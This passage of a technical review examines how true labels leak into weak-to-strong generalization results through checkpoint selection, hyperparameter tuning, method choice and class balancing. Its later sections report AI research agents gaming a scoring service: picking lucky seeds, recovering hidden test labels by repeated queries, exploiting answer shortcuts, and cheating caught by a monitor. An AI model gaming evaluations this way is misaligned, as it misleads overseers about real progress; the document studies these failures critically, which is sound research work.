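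Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the experimenter scores each on 1,000 questions. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.26 percentage points. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top checkpoint will score about 1.9 points above its true accuracy on average. If the supervisor and ceiling are 20 points apart, this adds about 10 points to PGR, as much as the reported advantage of true-label over weak-label stopping on the language tasks. If they are 10 points apart, similar to the gaps on the three benchmarks in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, it adds about 19.

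Training to the end and stopping on weak labels don't inflate the result this way, because neither uses test scores to choose the checkpoint. Noise in their scores is as likely to lower the result as to raise it.

Real differences between checkpoints reduce the share of the winner's lead that comes from luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for systems that try K changes to a model and keep the one with the best measured result. Leaving out errors that affect all candidates equally, the expected overstatement is

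(1 − h²) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores across candidates, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal values, or 1.54 for ten. In the example, if the checkpoints' true accuracies also had a standard deviation of 1.26 points, h² would be one half. The best-scoring checkpoint would then lead the average by about 2.8 points, of which half would be real.

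The calculation also assumed independent scores, but experimenters normally test all the checkpoints from a run on the same questions. If the test set happens to be easy, every checkpoint scores higher, which doesn't help one beat another. Luck can affect the ranking only on questions where the checkpoints give different answers. Two checkpoints from one run usually agree on most questions, so luck can affect their ranking less than it could if their scores were independent.

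For a two-class task with ten equally accurate checkpoints, the bonus depends on how often any two of them differ:

| Questions on which two checkpoints differ | Correlation of their scores | Expected bonus in accuracy | Expected bonus in PGR, with a 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% (unrelated errors) | 0 | 1.9 points | 10 points |
| 10% | 0.69 | 1.1 points | 5 points |
| 4% | 0.88 | 0.7 points | 3 points |

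*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) studies the same bias on public leaderboards, where the top-ranked language model tends to have an inflated score. It estimates a correction by resampling and allows for any pattern of correlation between models on a task. The same approach should work for checkpoints.

Small test sets can make the bias much worse. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a project that chose checkpoints by their scores on 36 questions. At that size, the 95% margin of error near 50% accuracy is about ±16 points, and the differences between neighbouring checkpoints were smaller than the noise. The peak scores fell by 7–11 points on a 500-question test. One version of the method was still the best of its family on the larger test, so an inflated score doesn't necessarily mean the experimenter picked the wrong model.

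The experimenter can choose the checkpoint on one half of the questions with true labels and report its score on the other half. Good luck on the first half doesn't carry over to the second, so the bonus disappears on average. The experimenter can then swap the halves and average the two results, which uses every question for reporting. The choice of checkpoint is noisier, though, because each half has fewer questions. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a related split to measure the bias directly, by comparing a chosen checkpoint's apparent gain on the questions used to choose it with its gain on unseen questions.

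Choosing the checkpoint on one set of examples and reporting the result on another removes the gain from lucky selection, but ground truth still leaks in because the choice uses true labels. The result is therefore an unbiased estimate of what ideal stopping could achieve.

Luck alone probably doesn't explain the gains that Burns and colleagues measured. Chance wouldn't make accuracy peak early and then fall mainly in the pairs with a wide gap. On the same benchmarks, the confidence loss reduced the advantage of true-label over weak-label stopping across wide gaps from 15 points to about 5. If luck helped students equally with and without the confidence loss, it can account for at most about 5 of the original 15 points. That assumption is only approximate, because students trained with the confidence loss may change fewer answers between checkpoints, which would reduce the gain from luck.

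### A replication with weak-label stopping

EleutherAI provides the best evidence here that correction doesn't depend on true-label stopping. Its supervisor, Qwen1.5 0.5B, and its student, Llama 3 8B, trained for up to three epochs, and the student's early stopping used weak labels. The student outperformed its supervisor, giving a positive PGR, on all 21 data sets that left a gap to recover. Chance variation in test scores would be very unlikely to favour the student in all 21 cases, and choosing when to stop using weak labels doesn't inflate those scores.

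Because these PGRs come from ROC AUC, they don't guarantee that every student was also more accurate than its supervisor at a fixed cut-off. The replication shows that students can improve on their supervisors without true-label stopping, but EleutherAI didn't report what such stopping would have achieved, so it's unclear how much better the best checkpoints were.

Its default training included the confidence loss with α at 0.5, but this seems unlikely to explain the improvement. When EleutherAI compared the confidence loss with plain cross-entropy, it did better on 16 of the 21 data sets, but the evidence for a typical benefit was weak, with p-values of 0.135 and 0.079 in two one-sided tests. Counting only wins and losses would give a p-value of about 0.013, which suggests that many of the wins were small and some of the losses were larger.

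EleutherAI had not expected a large effect at this scale. If GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters and training compute grows with the square of model size, EleutherAI's student used about 1/60,000 of GPT-4's compute and the supervisor about 1/16,000,000. In the original study, the confidence loss made little difference for pairs in that range. It helped much larger students, which also stood to lose the most from stopping on weak labels.

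## How true labels enter through hyperparameters and method choice

True labels can affect the result even when researchers use only weak labels to decide when to stop each run, as EleutherAI did. The researchers also choose the learning rate, the loss and the list of tasks, and they may look at true accuracy when they do. A paper can describe its stopping rule accurately without explaining how the researchers made these choices.

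| Choice | What a researcher with true labels can do |
|---|---|
| Number of epochs | Try several and keep the one with the most accurate final student |
| Learning rate | Pick a rate low enough that training ends before much copying |
| Loss weights | Give the confidence loss more weight only for the students it helps |
| Random seed | Run several and report the best |
| Method | Drop methods that score badly, or use a different one for each task |
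| Tasks | Leave out data sets on which the student did not improve |
| Class balance | Build the true share of each class into the training |

The random seed, which sets things like the order of the training examples, is the simplest case. The best of five normally distributed results is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. In the digit experiment by Oh and colleagues, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was at least 1.2 points. At that spread, reporting the best of five seeds adds about 1.4 points of accuracy, or 7 PGR points if supervisor and ceiling are 20 points apart. Some of this gain may be real, since some seeds do produce better students, but a trainer with only weak labels couldn't tell which ones.

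### A fixed number of epochs can be early stopping

Take the invented run from the comparison of stopping rules, and suppose that an epoch lasts 200 steps. The student's accuracy is 0.815 after one epoch, 0.796 after two and 0.786 after three. A researcher who has seen these numbers might write, "We train for one epoch and do not use early stopping." The reported PGR is then 0.575, exactly what true-label stopping gave. The researcher has in effect used true-label stopping with three checkpoints to choose from. (The match is rarely this exact, because many training schedules lower the learning rate towards the planned end of the run, so a one-epoch run differs a little from the first third of a three-epoch run.)

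An exercise in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) contrasts a procedure that always returns the model after 100 epochs with one that trains for T epochs and returns the model with the lowest validation error. For a model fixed in advance and n validation examples, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the true error, with probability at least 1 − δ, below

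validation error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For the best of T models, ln(T/δ) replaces ln(1/δ) in the margin. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points for a model fixed in advance and 4.8 for the best of five. The smaller margin applies only if the experimenter chooses the number of epochs before seeing any validation errors. The larger margin accounts only for chance, and a real supervisor would still lack the true labels.

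Choosing the number of epochs by true accuracy leaks less when the same number must be used for every task. Suppose that PGR after one, two and three epochs is 0.60, 0.45 and 0.35 on one task, and 0.30, 0.40 and 0.45 on another. Choosing the best number for each task gives an average PGR of 0.525, while the best common number gives 0.45 and a random one gives 0.425 on average. In this example, most of the gain from using true accuracy comes from choosing separately for each task.

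Burns and colleagues trained for a different number of epochs on each kind of task without explaining why. They probably didn't choose the numbers to make the results look better. Reward models were trained for one epoch, and accuracy for the widest gaps between supervisor and student was already falling well before it ended, so a researcher tuning the length on true accuracy would have stopped sooner.

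Lowering the learning rate can have the same effect as training for fewer epochs. In the two-direction linear model, the risk depends on the training time t, which for small steps is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. A run of 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.01 ends at t = 10, with a risk of 0.256. At a rate of 0.0023, all 1,000 steps take the run only to t = 2.3, which is the best stopping time and has a risk of 0.037. The optimisers used for language models adapt their step sizes, so the two changes are less exactly equivalent for those models.

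### Choosing a method and the tasks to report

Results from *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* make it possible to estimate how much method choice can add. The study compared its own method with six others: plain fine-tuning, the confidence loss and four further losses. A 14-billion-parameter student learned three tasks (SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA) from each of two supervisors. Averaging the published PGRs of the six gives:

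| How someone picks among the six methods | PGR with GPT-2 as supervisor | PGR with Qwen 1.8B as supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 23% | 36% |
| Best average over the three tasks | 28% | 42% |
| Best for each task separately | 32% | 46% |

Picking the method for each task by test score adds nine or ten PGR points over a blind choice, about as much as true-label stopping added over weak-label stopping in the original study. Part of this gain is luck in the test scores. The best single method also changed with the supervisor. For GPT-2 it was a reverse-KL loss, which measures the mismatch with the weak labels differently. For Qwen it was a product loss, which trains the student on the product of the supervisor's and the student's own probabilities, rescaled to sum to one.

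Leaving out a task can change the result even more. With GPT-2 as supervisor, the confidence loss had a PGR of 61% on SciQ, 27% on CosmosQA and −11% on BoolQ. Its lead over plain fine-tuning averages 2 points across the three tasks, but would average nearly 11 without BoolQ. The study reported all three, so readers can see the failure on BoolQ.

Leaving out a data set is sometimes legitimate. EleutherAI dropped four because they left no gap to recover. Checking for a gap requires true labels, but the rule doesn't depend on the student's score, so it doesn't favour data sets where the student did well.

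### Balanced classes

The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues uses true labels in a less obvious way. It sets the threshold for counting the student's answer as "correct" so that half of each batch falls above it, which relies on knowing that half the answers are correct.

Suppose the student leans towards "correct" on 20 of the 32 examples in a batch. The threshold changes the four of these it is least sure of to "incorrect". If 16 of the examples are really correct and the student ranks them well, those changes fix four errors. If 20 are really correct, they create four errors. Even in a balanced data set, the number of correct answers in a random batch will typically be two or three away from 16, so the threshold is only roughly right.

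The experimenters balanced the classes themselves. Where one class made up more than 55% of a data set, they randomly dropped examples from it until the two classes were equal. They also tried to keep equal numbers of right and wrong answers for each multiple-choice question. Balancing the student's training data this way requires true labels, which a real supervisor would not have.

How much this helped is uncertain. Burns and colleagues report that the balancing threshold had a small or neutral effect for most pairs and data sets but made a significant improvement in a few settings. Some related losses that reward confidence gave negative results on highly imbalanced data or without the balancing step. For unbalanced tasks, Burns and colleagues recommend computing the share from the supervisor's predictions. This avoids true labels but passes on the supervisor's bias. If the supervisor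 accepts 60% of answers when only half are right, the threshold will be set to accept 60% too.

### What Burns and colleagues disclosed

Burns and colleagues disclose in a footnote that they evaluated students against true labels many times while developing their methods. They say they held out GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks throughout the project. They add in an appendix that they tuned hyperparameters only on smaller models and on 8 of the 22 language data sets. That leaves 14 data sets (64%) rather than about half, perhaps because they looked at results on a few of these without tuning on them.

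This guards well against settings that only suit the cases used to develop them. If the researchers had fitted their settings to chance features of the eight data sets, or to quirks of small models, the gains should have shrunk on the other data sets and on GPT-4. The headline gain from the confidence loss came from the largest student, which was not used for tuning, but it is a median that includes the eight tuning data sets. The full plots number every data set and identify 5 to 12 as the tuning set, so a reader can look at the others separately.

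Tuning on some tasks and testing on others also resembles real use, because future developers could choose settings on tasks whose answers people can check, then apply them to tasks whose answers nobody can check. True labels would still guide the choice, but the developers would actually have those labels.

The weakness is that the held-out tasks are so similar to the tuning tasks. Both sets are public benchmarks with two balanced classes and supervisors from the same family of models. The experiments with flipped labels showed that how fast a student copies its supervisor's errors depends heavily on the type of error, and errors on questions beyond human competence may be of a different type. A setting that carries over from one benchmark to another might not work on those questions.

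Chess and reward modelling had no held-out tasks, so the held-out model was their only protection. The confidence loss had a higher maximum weight for the largest students. It is unclear from the description of the loss how tuning on smaller models led to that value, though it may extend a trend across model sizes.

Choosing a different method for each setting can leak information from true labels, and holding out tasks cannot prevent this. The paper's opening results use the confidence loss for a language task, generative fine-tuning for reward modelling, and bootstrapping for chess. In bootstrapping, the supervisor trains a slightly larger model, which then labels data for a larger one still, and so on up to the student. This improved results on chess, but in preliminary experiments it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. A developer without true labels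 would not know which of the three methods to use. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that none of their methods works consistently in all settings and call them proofs of concept.

Burns and colleagues also list methods that they tried and dropped. One kept only the 5–20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping at around 70–80%, so deciding whether to use it requires an estimate of the supervisor's accuracy. They also dropped the product loss, which beat plain fine-tuning on two tasks in preliminary experiments but did much worse than the confidence loss. In the later comparison with a Qwen supervisor, the product loss had a higher average PGR than the confidence loss, 42% against 38%. Burns and colleagues warn that they did not tune every method fully, so some of those they dropped may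 work well with more effort.

Summaries tend to leave out qualifications like these. The paper by Burns and colleagues says that stopping on true labels "does not constitute a valid method", but OpenAI's announcement of it lists "optimal early stopping", alongside bootstrapping, among the approaches that showed "signs of life".

### A controlled test of clean and weak selection

The closest controlled test comes from a neighbouring field. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, studied weakly supervised learning, in which hand-written rules or other cheap sources label the training data. For film reviews, one rule marks a review as positive if it contains "beautiful", "handsome" or "talented". Another marks it as negative if it contains "than this" or "than the movie". They used eight English data sets:

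| Task | Data sets | Quality of the weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting texts or questions | AGNews, IMDb, Yelp, TREC | 63–81% accuracy |
| Naming the relation between two things | SemEval, ChemProt | 77% and 55% accuracy |
| Finding names in text | CoNLL-03, OntoNotes | F1 scores of 60 and 59 |

An F1 score falls both when a system misses names and when it marks names that aren't there.

All five training methods used the pretrained language model RoBERTa-base. The simplest is plain fine-tuning on weak labels. L2R and MLC also use a set of clean labels during training. L2R uses them to decide how much each weak label should count, and MLC uses them to correct the weak labels. BOND and COSINE train the model partly on its own predictions.

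Zhu and colleagues varied how they chose the hyperparameters and the stopping time. In one version they used clean validation labels, as earlier papers had. In another, the same rules that had labelled the training data labelled the validation data too. In the last, they drew five sets of hyperparameters at random and used no validation data, which ruled out L2R and MLC. They repeated each experiment five times and measured the relative gain over the weak labels:

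gain = (student's score − weak labels' score) / weak labels' score

If the rules are right on 74% of reviews and the student on 81.4%, the gain is 10%.

When settings were selected on clean labels, all five methods beat the weak labels, and the more elaborate ones, such as COSINE and L2R, did so by a wider margin. The methods barely beat the weak labels when settings were selected on weak labels, which worked no better than choosing settings at random.

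The experiment used clean labels to select the hyperparameters and the stopping time together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The search ranges also allow 9 combinations of settings for plain fine-tuning and 216 for COSINE. A method with more combinations can gain more from selection on clean labels, so this selection may have favoured the elaborate methods partly for that reason.

When models were selected on clean labels, a handful of clean examples per class was usually enough to beat the weak labels. The benefit levelled off at around 30 examples per class, or 200 sentences for named-entity recognition. This raised the question of why those clean labels shouldn't be used for training.

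Zhu and colleagues trained directly on the clean validation examples, with fixed hyperparameters and a fixed 6,000 steps so that the comparison needed no validation data. Training on the full clean validation sets beat the weakly supervised methods in all but one case. With smaller clean sets, the result depended on the task. COSINE, which used the clean examples only for selection, did better with fewer than five examples per class. With ten per class, one form of direct training was ahead on three of the four text-sorting tasks. On the relation tasks, direct training often needed 10–20 examples per class to beat COSINE. It needed 50 sentences on CoNLL-03 and 400 on OntoNotes, where 400 is 0.3% of the number of weakly labelled sentences that COSINE trained on.

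Training on both weak and clean labels worked better than training on only one kind. When each method was followed by training on the clean labels, plain fine-tuning on weak labels matched or beat COSINE and L2R. But with 50 clean examples per class (or 500 sentences), starting from weak labels added less than one percentage point on six of the eight data sets.

Researchers in other fields have raised the same problem. In 2018, Oliver and colleagues criticised work on semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones, because researchers trained on a few hundred labels but kept thousands more for choosing hyperparameters. In 2021, Perez, Kiela and Cho made a similar criticism of few-shot learning, where a model is meant to learn a task from a handful of examples but researchers needed extra examples to choose the prompt. Zhu and colleagues report that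 later work in both fields has often responded by fixing hyperparameters across data sets or strictly limiting the validation data.

### Whether the result carries over to stronger students

EleutherAI and Burns et al. both found that students outperformed their supervisors on language tasks even when early stopping used weak labels. The finding that no method works without selection on clean labels therefore does not carry over to these tasks.

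One likely reason is that rules make errors that are easy to copy. If a rule looks for the word "talented", the text itself contains the cue for the rule's mistakes, much as it did when Burns and colleagues put the supervisor's answer in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues name the use of rules as a limitation, since weak labels from other sources, including language models, may behave differently. Training was also longer, which gave the students more time to copy errors. The settings for BOND and COSINE allow phases of 5,000 steps in batches of 32, which is eight epochs on IMDb and more than 90 on the small SemEval set. The language students in the original study trained for two epochs.

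The student's strength also matters. Zhu and colleagues also compared the original RoBERTa-base, pretrained on 100 billion words, with versions pretrained on 1 million and 10 million. With little pretraining, the model fitted the weak labels faster than the true ones and struggled to beat the weak labels at any point. With full pretraining, it was more accurate on true labels early in training and then drifted towards the weak ones. A stronger student therefore makes more corrections that it could keep, which helps explain the positive results without clean selection. Its accuracy also peaks higher, so leakage from using true labels to find that peak could add more to its score.

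The advice to train on clean labels directly probably applies even more to strong students. Burns and colleagues found that, for their largest models, putting five correctly labelled examples in the prompt was competitive with fine-tuning on true labels across seven language tasks. A study that uses hundreds of true labels to choose settings for such a model could have got much of the same performance by putting five of them in the prompt. On tasks that people can't check, there are no clean labels for training or for choosing settings, so the only relevant comparison is between selecting settings with weak labels and not selecting them at all.

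By contrast, *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) suggests that clean labels may be better used to filter weak labels than to train the student directly. The method trains a small network on labelled data to predict, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether each weak label is right. The student then trains only on the labels the network rates most likely to be right. With chess puzzles, 1,000 true labels were enough for a usable filter: given one right move and one wrong one, it scored the right one higher about 84% of the time. A 4-billion-parameter student trained directly on 1,000 true labels solved only 1.6% of puzzles. However, the paper tested only how well the 1,000-label filter ranked moves, not how well students trained on its selected labels would perform.

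With larger amounts of data, the filtered weak labels compared well even with true ones. In chess, students trained on them did significantly better than students trained on the same number of true labels in four of eight settings. This is evidence against always using true labels to train the student, at least where the task takes thousands of examples to learn. The comparison does not count the true labels used to train the filter, which in chess came from the same source as the student's puzzles.

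### What recent papers use and disclose

Several recent methods openly use true labels. For general-knowledge questions, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained their filter on one labelled benchmark and applied it to others. For mathematics, they trained it on an easier labelled set and applied it to harder problems. A real supervisor could do the same if people can check the easier questions. An optional step is more demanding, because it uses a small labelled set from the target task to set the confidence cut-off for keeping a label. It picks the loosest cut-off for which a bound on the share of wrong labels stays below 10%. This bound is valid for a single cut-off fixed in advance, but the procedure compares many, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave the correction for this to an appendix.

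*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses true labels from a different data set, ARC, to train the student to predict which questions it can answer. On those questions the student learns from its own answers, and on the rest it learns from weak labels, which the method first adjusts towards the labels of similar questions. The study's tests with parts removed show what the ARC labels contributed when Qwen 1.8B was the supervisor:

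| Version | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 45% | 18% | 21% |
| Adjusted weak labels, no ARC labels | 63% | 31% | 21% |
| Full method | 71% | 41% | 45% |

The part that depends on true labels adds 8, 10 and 24 PGR points, and on CosmosQA it accounts for the entire gain. The study discloses its use of ARC, but the six rival methods had no such labels, so the comparison with them is uneven. Replacing ARC as the extra data set with CosmosQA or Winogrande moved SciQ accuracy between 89.8% and 90.7%, a range of about 9 PGR points because the weak-to-strong gap is so narrow. The main results use ARC throughout, even though CosmosQA did slightly better on SciQ, so there is no sign that the researchers picked the best data set for each task.

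In newer work on reasoning, true answers can enter the training itself. *Allspark* (2026) describes a method from *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) in which a verifier, which checks the student's answers, drives the training, and the weak model's improvement only rescales the updates. If the verifier compares those answers with known solutions, as is common in mathematics, the student learns partly from true labels, and its result is a poorer measure of what weak supervision can achieve alone.

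Researchers can also tune their analysis measures on true labels. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) tests a measure, computed from the models' internal representations, that is meant to predict how well students will perform. In one of its three experiments, the researchers tuned the measure's settings for each data set, within ranges that allow 98 combinations, and reported the best result. They disclose this, and in a separate check on another experiment, most settings still gave a positive correlation, though some gave a weaker one.

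The reasons that recent papers give for their choices vary a good deal:

| Work | Choice | Basis for it |
|---|---|---|
| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Two epochs, batches of 32 | Defaults from OpenAI's code |
| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Checkpoint within the run | Not stated |
| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Four settings of the new method, the same in all experiments | Not stated |
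| Shi and colleagues | Strictness of the filter on weak labels | Results given for seven or eight levels, so the best one depends on test scores |
| *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* | Weight of 0.2 in the confidence loss | Small batches could make training unstable |
| Yao, Wang and colleagues | One epoch | To limit overfitting |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | Settings of the filter network | Grid search |
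| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | Number of examples for the student | The same for every method compared |
| *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Settings of the predictive measure, in one experiment | Best result on each data set |
| Wen and colleagues | Training method | AI agents searched for it using scores on their submissions |

Using the same four settings across three tasks and two supervisors allows much less leakage than tuning them for each task. The lack of an explanation for those values isn't evidence of leakage, but it means readers can't tell whether the researchers took them from earlier work or tried many and compared test accuracy. Zhu and colleagues recommend that papers state how they selected their models, how far the selection relied on clean data, and how many clean examples direct training would need to reach the same score.

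## What happens when methods are searched for by their test score

A researcher who tunes by hand might compare a few dozen versions of a method against true labels. AI agents can compare far more. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues had nine agents search for better weak-to-strong training methods, and the search reached a PGR of 0.97 on a task where two of the researchers had reached 0.23.

### How the agents searched

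The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's language models. Each had its own workspace for writing code and training models. They shared findings on a forum and exchanged code. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data, and let the agents decide the rest.

The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. One test set came from the same sources as the training data (HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3), and another came from different benchmarks (RM-Bench and RewardBench 2). The agents' workspaces contained no true labels. A remote service compared each submission with the true labels and returned a PGR. Agents could submit as often as they liked.

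For the human result, two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods:

- training on the weak labels;
- training only on labels the supervisor was confident about;
- drawing answers out of the student without labels;
- training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor.

The agents worked for a combined 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000. They could also invent methods, so the comparison is between a small search over known methods and a large search over new ones.

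The breadth of the search also affected the result. Anthropic reports that agents without separate starting points soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human PGR, well short of 0.97. Both searches used the same supervisor, student and data.

### Methods that use no true labels themselves

Wen and colleagues describe several of the methods that the agents found:

| Method | PGR on chat preferences |
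|---|---|
| Favour training examples where the weak label agrees with a pattern in the student's activations, then train the student to give the same preference when the two replies swap places | 0.93 |
| Estimate where the supervisor errs and combine its labels with the student's own preferences | 0.78 |
| Keep the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the student's internal representations | 0.75 |
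| Train for two epochs on the supervisor's most confident half, then for three on everything at half the learning rate | 0.68 |

None of these methods uses true labels while training the student, so a real supervisor could follow any of them. But the agents could test choices such as "half", "two epochs" and "three epochs" against true labels, which a real supervisor could not do.

A high PGR here also means something different from a high PGR under plain fine-tuning. Before training on the weak labels, several of the methods use the student's own knowledge to decide which labels to trust. Their scores indicate how much of that knowledge the right procedure can elicit, but are not evidence that a student trained in the ordinary way would correct more errors or keep its corrections for longer.

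### What each score reveals

The supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling don't change between submissions, so PGR is the student's test accuracy on another scale. If a new submission scores higher than the last one, more of its answers match the true labels. An agent that keeps the higher-scoring version has used those labels to choose, even though the agent has never seen them.

A single score on a test of 1,000 questions can take 1,001 values, so it carries at most about 10 bits of information. The answers to 1,000 balanced two-class questions contain about 1,000 bits, so a hundred scores could in principle carry as much information as the whole answer key. In practice they carry much less, because successive submissions tend to get similar scores, but the amount grows with every submission. Wen and colleagues acknowledge the consequence, writing that "essentially our test set is a validation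 set".

Keeping only the changes that raise the score introduces its own bias. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives the example of a change that lowers true PGR by 0.02, measured with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.02. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measurement overstates its effect by about 0.03 on average, so a loss of 0.02 appears as a gain of 0.01. A long search can accept many such changes, and its measured PGR then rises faster than its true PGR.

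In an extreme case, none of the measured improvement carries over to new data. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, a coding agent searched for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32. As the agent tried 34 methods, the average prediction error on the six models used in the search fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. The error on a seventh model, withheld from the search, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. This agent had access to the six models' results, so it could overfit more easily than agents that saw only scores.

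### Seeds, shortcuts and recovered labels

Some agents used the scores in ways that did little to find a better method. They tried different random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. In an extreme case, an agent built each new generation of models on the luckiest model from the previous one. Agents also used the scoring service to recover the true labels of a few test examples. A few labels barely change the score on a large test, but recovering them shows that removing labels from a workspace doesn't keep them secret if the scoring service allows unlimited queries.

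On mathematics and coding data, the agents found patterns that predicted the right answers without using the supervisor or the student's abilities. A test set from a different source didn't expose these shortcuts, because the same patterns held there. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main search on chat preferences, where they found such shortcuts harder to exploit.

Limiting the number of submissions suppressed the tricks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of searching. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions more carefully and went back to the same tricks.

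Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the mathematics and coding tasks. Disqualifying them deals with shortcuts but can't remove ordinary selection. An agent that honestly tries many methods and keeps the highest-scoring one is following the experiment's rules, but its choice still depends on true labels.

### How much of the gain could be luck

Luck alone is a poor explanation for a 0.74 rise in PGR, from 0.23 to 0.97. In the earlier example of a 1,000-question test with a 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, each score had a standard deviation of about 0.06 in PGR from chance alone. If 1,000 methods were equally good and had independent errors, the best score would exceed their true PGR by about 0.20 on average, or about 0.24 with 10,000 methods.

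This calculation covers a single round of selection. A search that builds each round on the last winner can accumulate more luck, and it can also fit real quirks of one data set, which no correction for chance would remove. The human figure may also reflect some selection, since those researchers tuned their methods, but the agents had many more chances to benefit from it. Testing the methods on other data gives a better idea of how much of the improvement was real.

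### Moving the methods to mathematics and code

Wen and colleagues applied two methods from the chat search to judging whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. They allowed themselves to tune hyperparameters on the new data, but not to add or remove parts of a method.

| Method | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Best method from the chat search | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| The other method | 0.75 | Worse than no improvement |

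The best method kept almost all of its PGR on mathematics and about half on code, where it still scored twice as high as the best human-tuned method. This is the strongest evidence that the search found something generally useful, because a method that scored well on chat only by luck would be unlikely to do well on mathematics.

The other method relied heavily on the answers the student gave before training, and this student was much worse at judging code than mathematics. A supervisor who couldn't check the code could not have told from the chat scores that the method would do harm.

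Tuning on the new data also makes these results somewhat optimistic. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, choosing the best of six methods separately for each task raised PGR by about 0.1 over a blind choice. If tuning hyperparameters added a similar amount here, then without it the mathematics result would still be high and the best method would still beat the human baseline on code, though by less. The experiment also covers only two methods and two new tasks, too few to estimate how often such methods transfer.

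The accounts differ on how the researchers picked the two methods. Wen and colleagues call them representative, while Anthropic calls them the two highest-performing in its summary. If they were the top two, their results are weaker evidence of how the agents' other methods would have performed.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers also tried one of the methods with Anthropic's production training system, on a data set of preferences for helpful chat replies. The student was Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model than the one used in the search. Their best configuration raised the score on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

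The method estimates where the supervisor errs, and it reached a PGR of 0.78 in the search. It has the untrained student choose between two replies, using several prompts and showing the replies in both orders. It then estimates how reliable the supervisor is on comparisons of that kind and combines the student's and supervisor's choices using Bayes' rule. The student trains on the resulting labels, which the method updates twice using the trained student's predictions.

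Suppose the supervisor prefers reply B, and on such comparisons it picks the better reply 70% of the time. If the student gives reply A a probability of 80%, the combined probability of A is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

and the new label favours A. If the student gives A only 52%, the result is 0.32, and the supervisor's choice stands. A student with weak preferences therefore ends up training on much the same labels as before.

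Wen and colleagues say the model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to elicit the model's knowledge, since they asked only for a one-token choice between A and B, with no reasoning beforehand. The method that failed on code had a similar weakness because it also depended on the student's judgement before training.

The trial on a production model gives no evidence that the gains carry over. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results "vanished in production", which is too strong for one trial of one method. The method tested was also not the one that scored 0.97, though the two are easy to confuse because Anthropic's own summary calls the tested method the agents' "most effective method".

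### Later work and criticism

No independent team appears to have repeated the search. The closest follow-up is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which Claude agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of models, such as deception and complying with harmful requests. The study didn't use weak labels, and the researchers kept some of the tests out of the search.

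For each behaviour, the agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers used a hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tested the chosen one with Petri, an automated audit that played no part in the selection. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. The chosen methods also did better in almost all the audits, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. So a search guided by scores can find methods that also work on tests the search never used.

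But when the agents could see only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise. The April search also used a single task, though its test data came from more than one source. Chen and colleagues accept that the top score among about 150 methods is "biased upwards". Their monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported method.

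A trial on a production-grade model had a more encouraging result. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that the best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. The search used Petri audits to compare those attempts, so the 65% is itself a score selected for being high.

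Other researchers have questioned how well success on a scored task generalizes. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) lists the April study among systems where the gap between the score and true quality is often large. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that people must still judge whether agents have improved the intended property or only its measurement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to answer the research questions from two unpublished papers, with no score to raise. The agents handled the engineering but made little progress on the questions, and the original researchers rejected both resulting papers.

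### What a supervisor without true labels could expect

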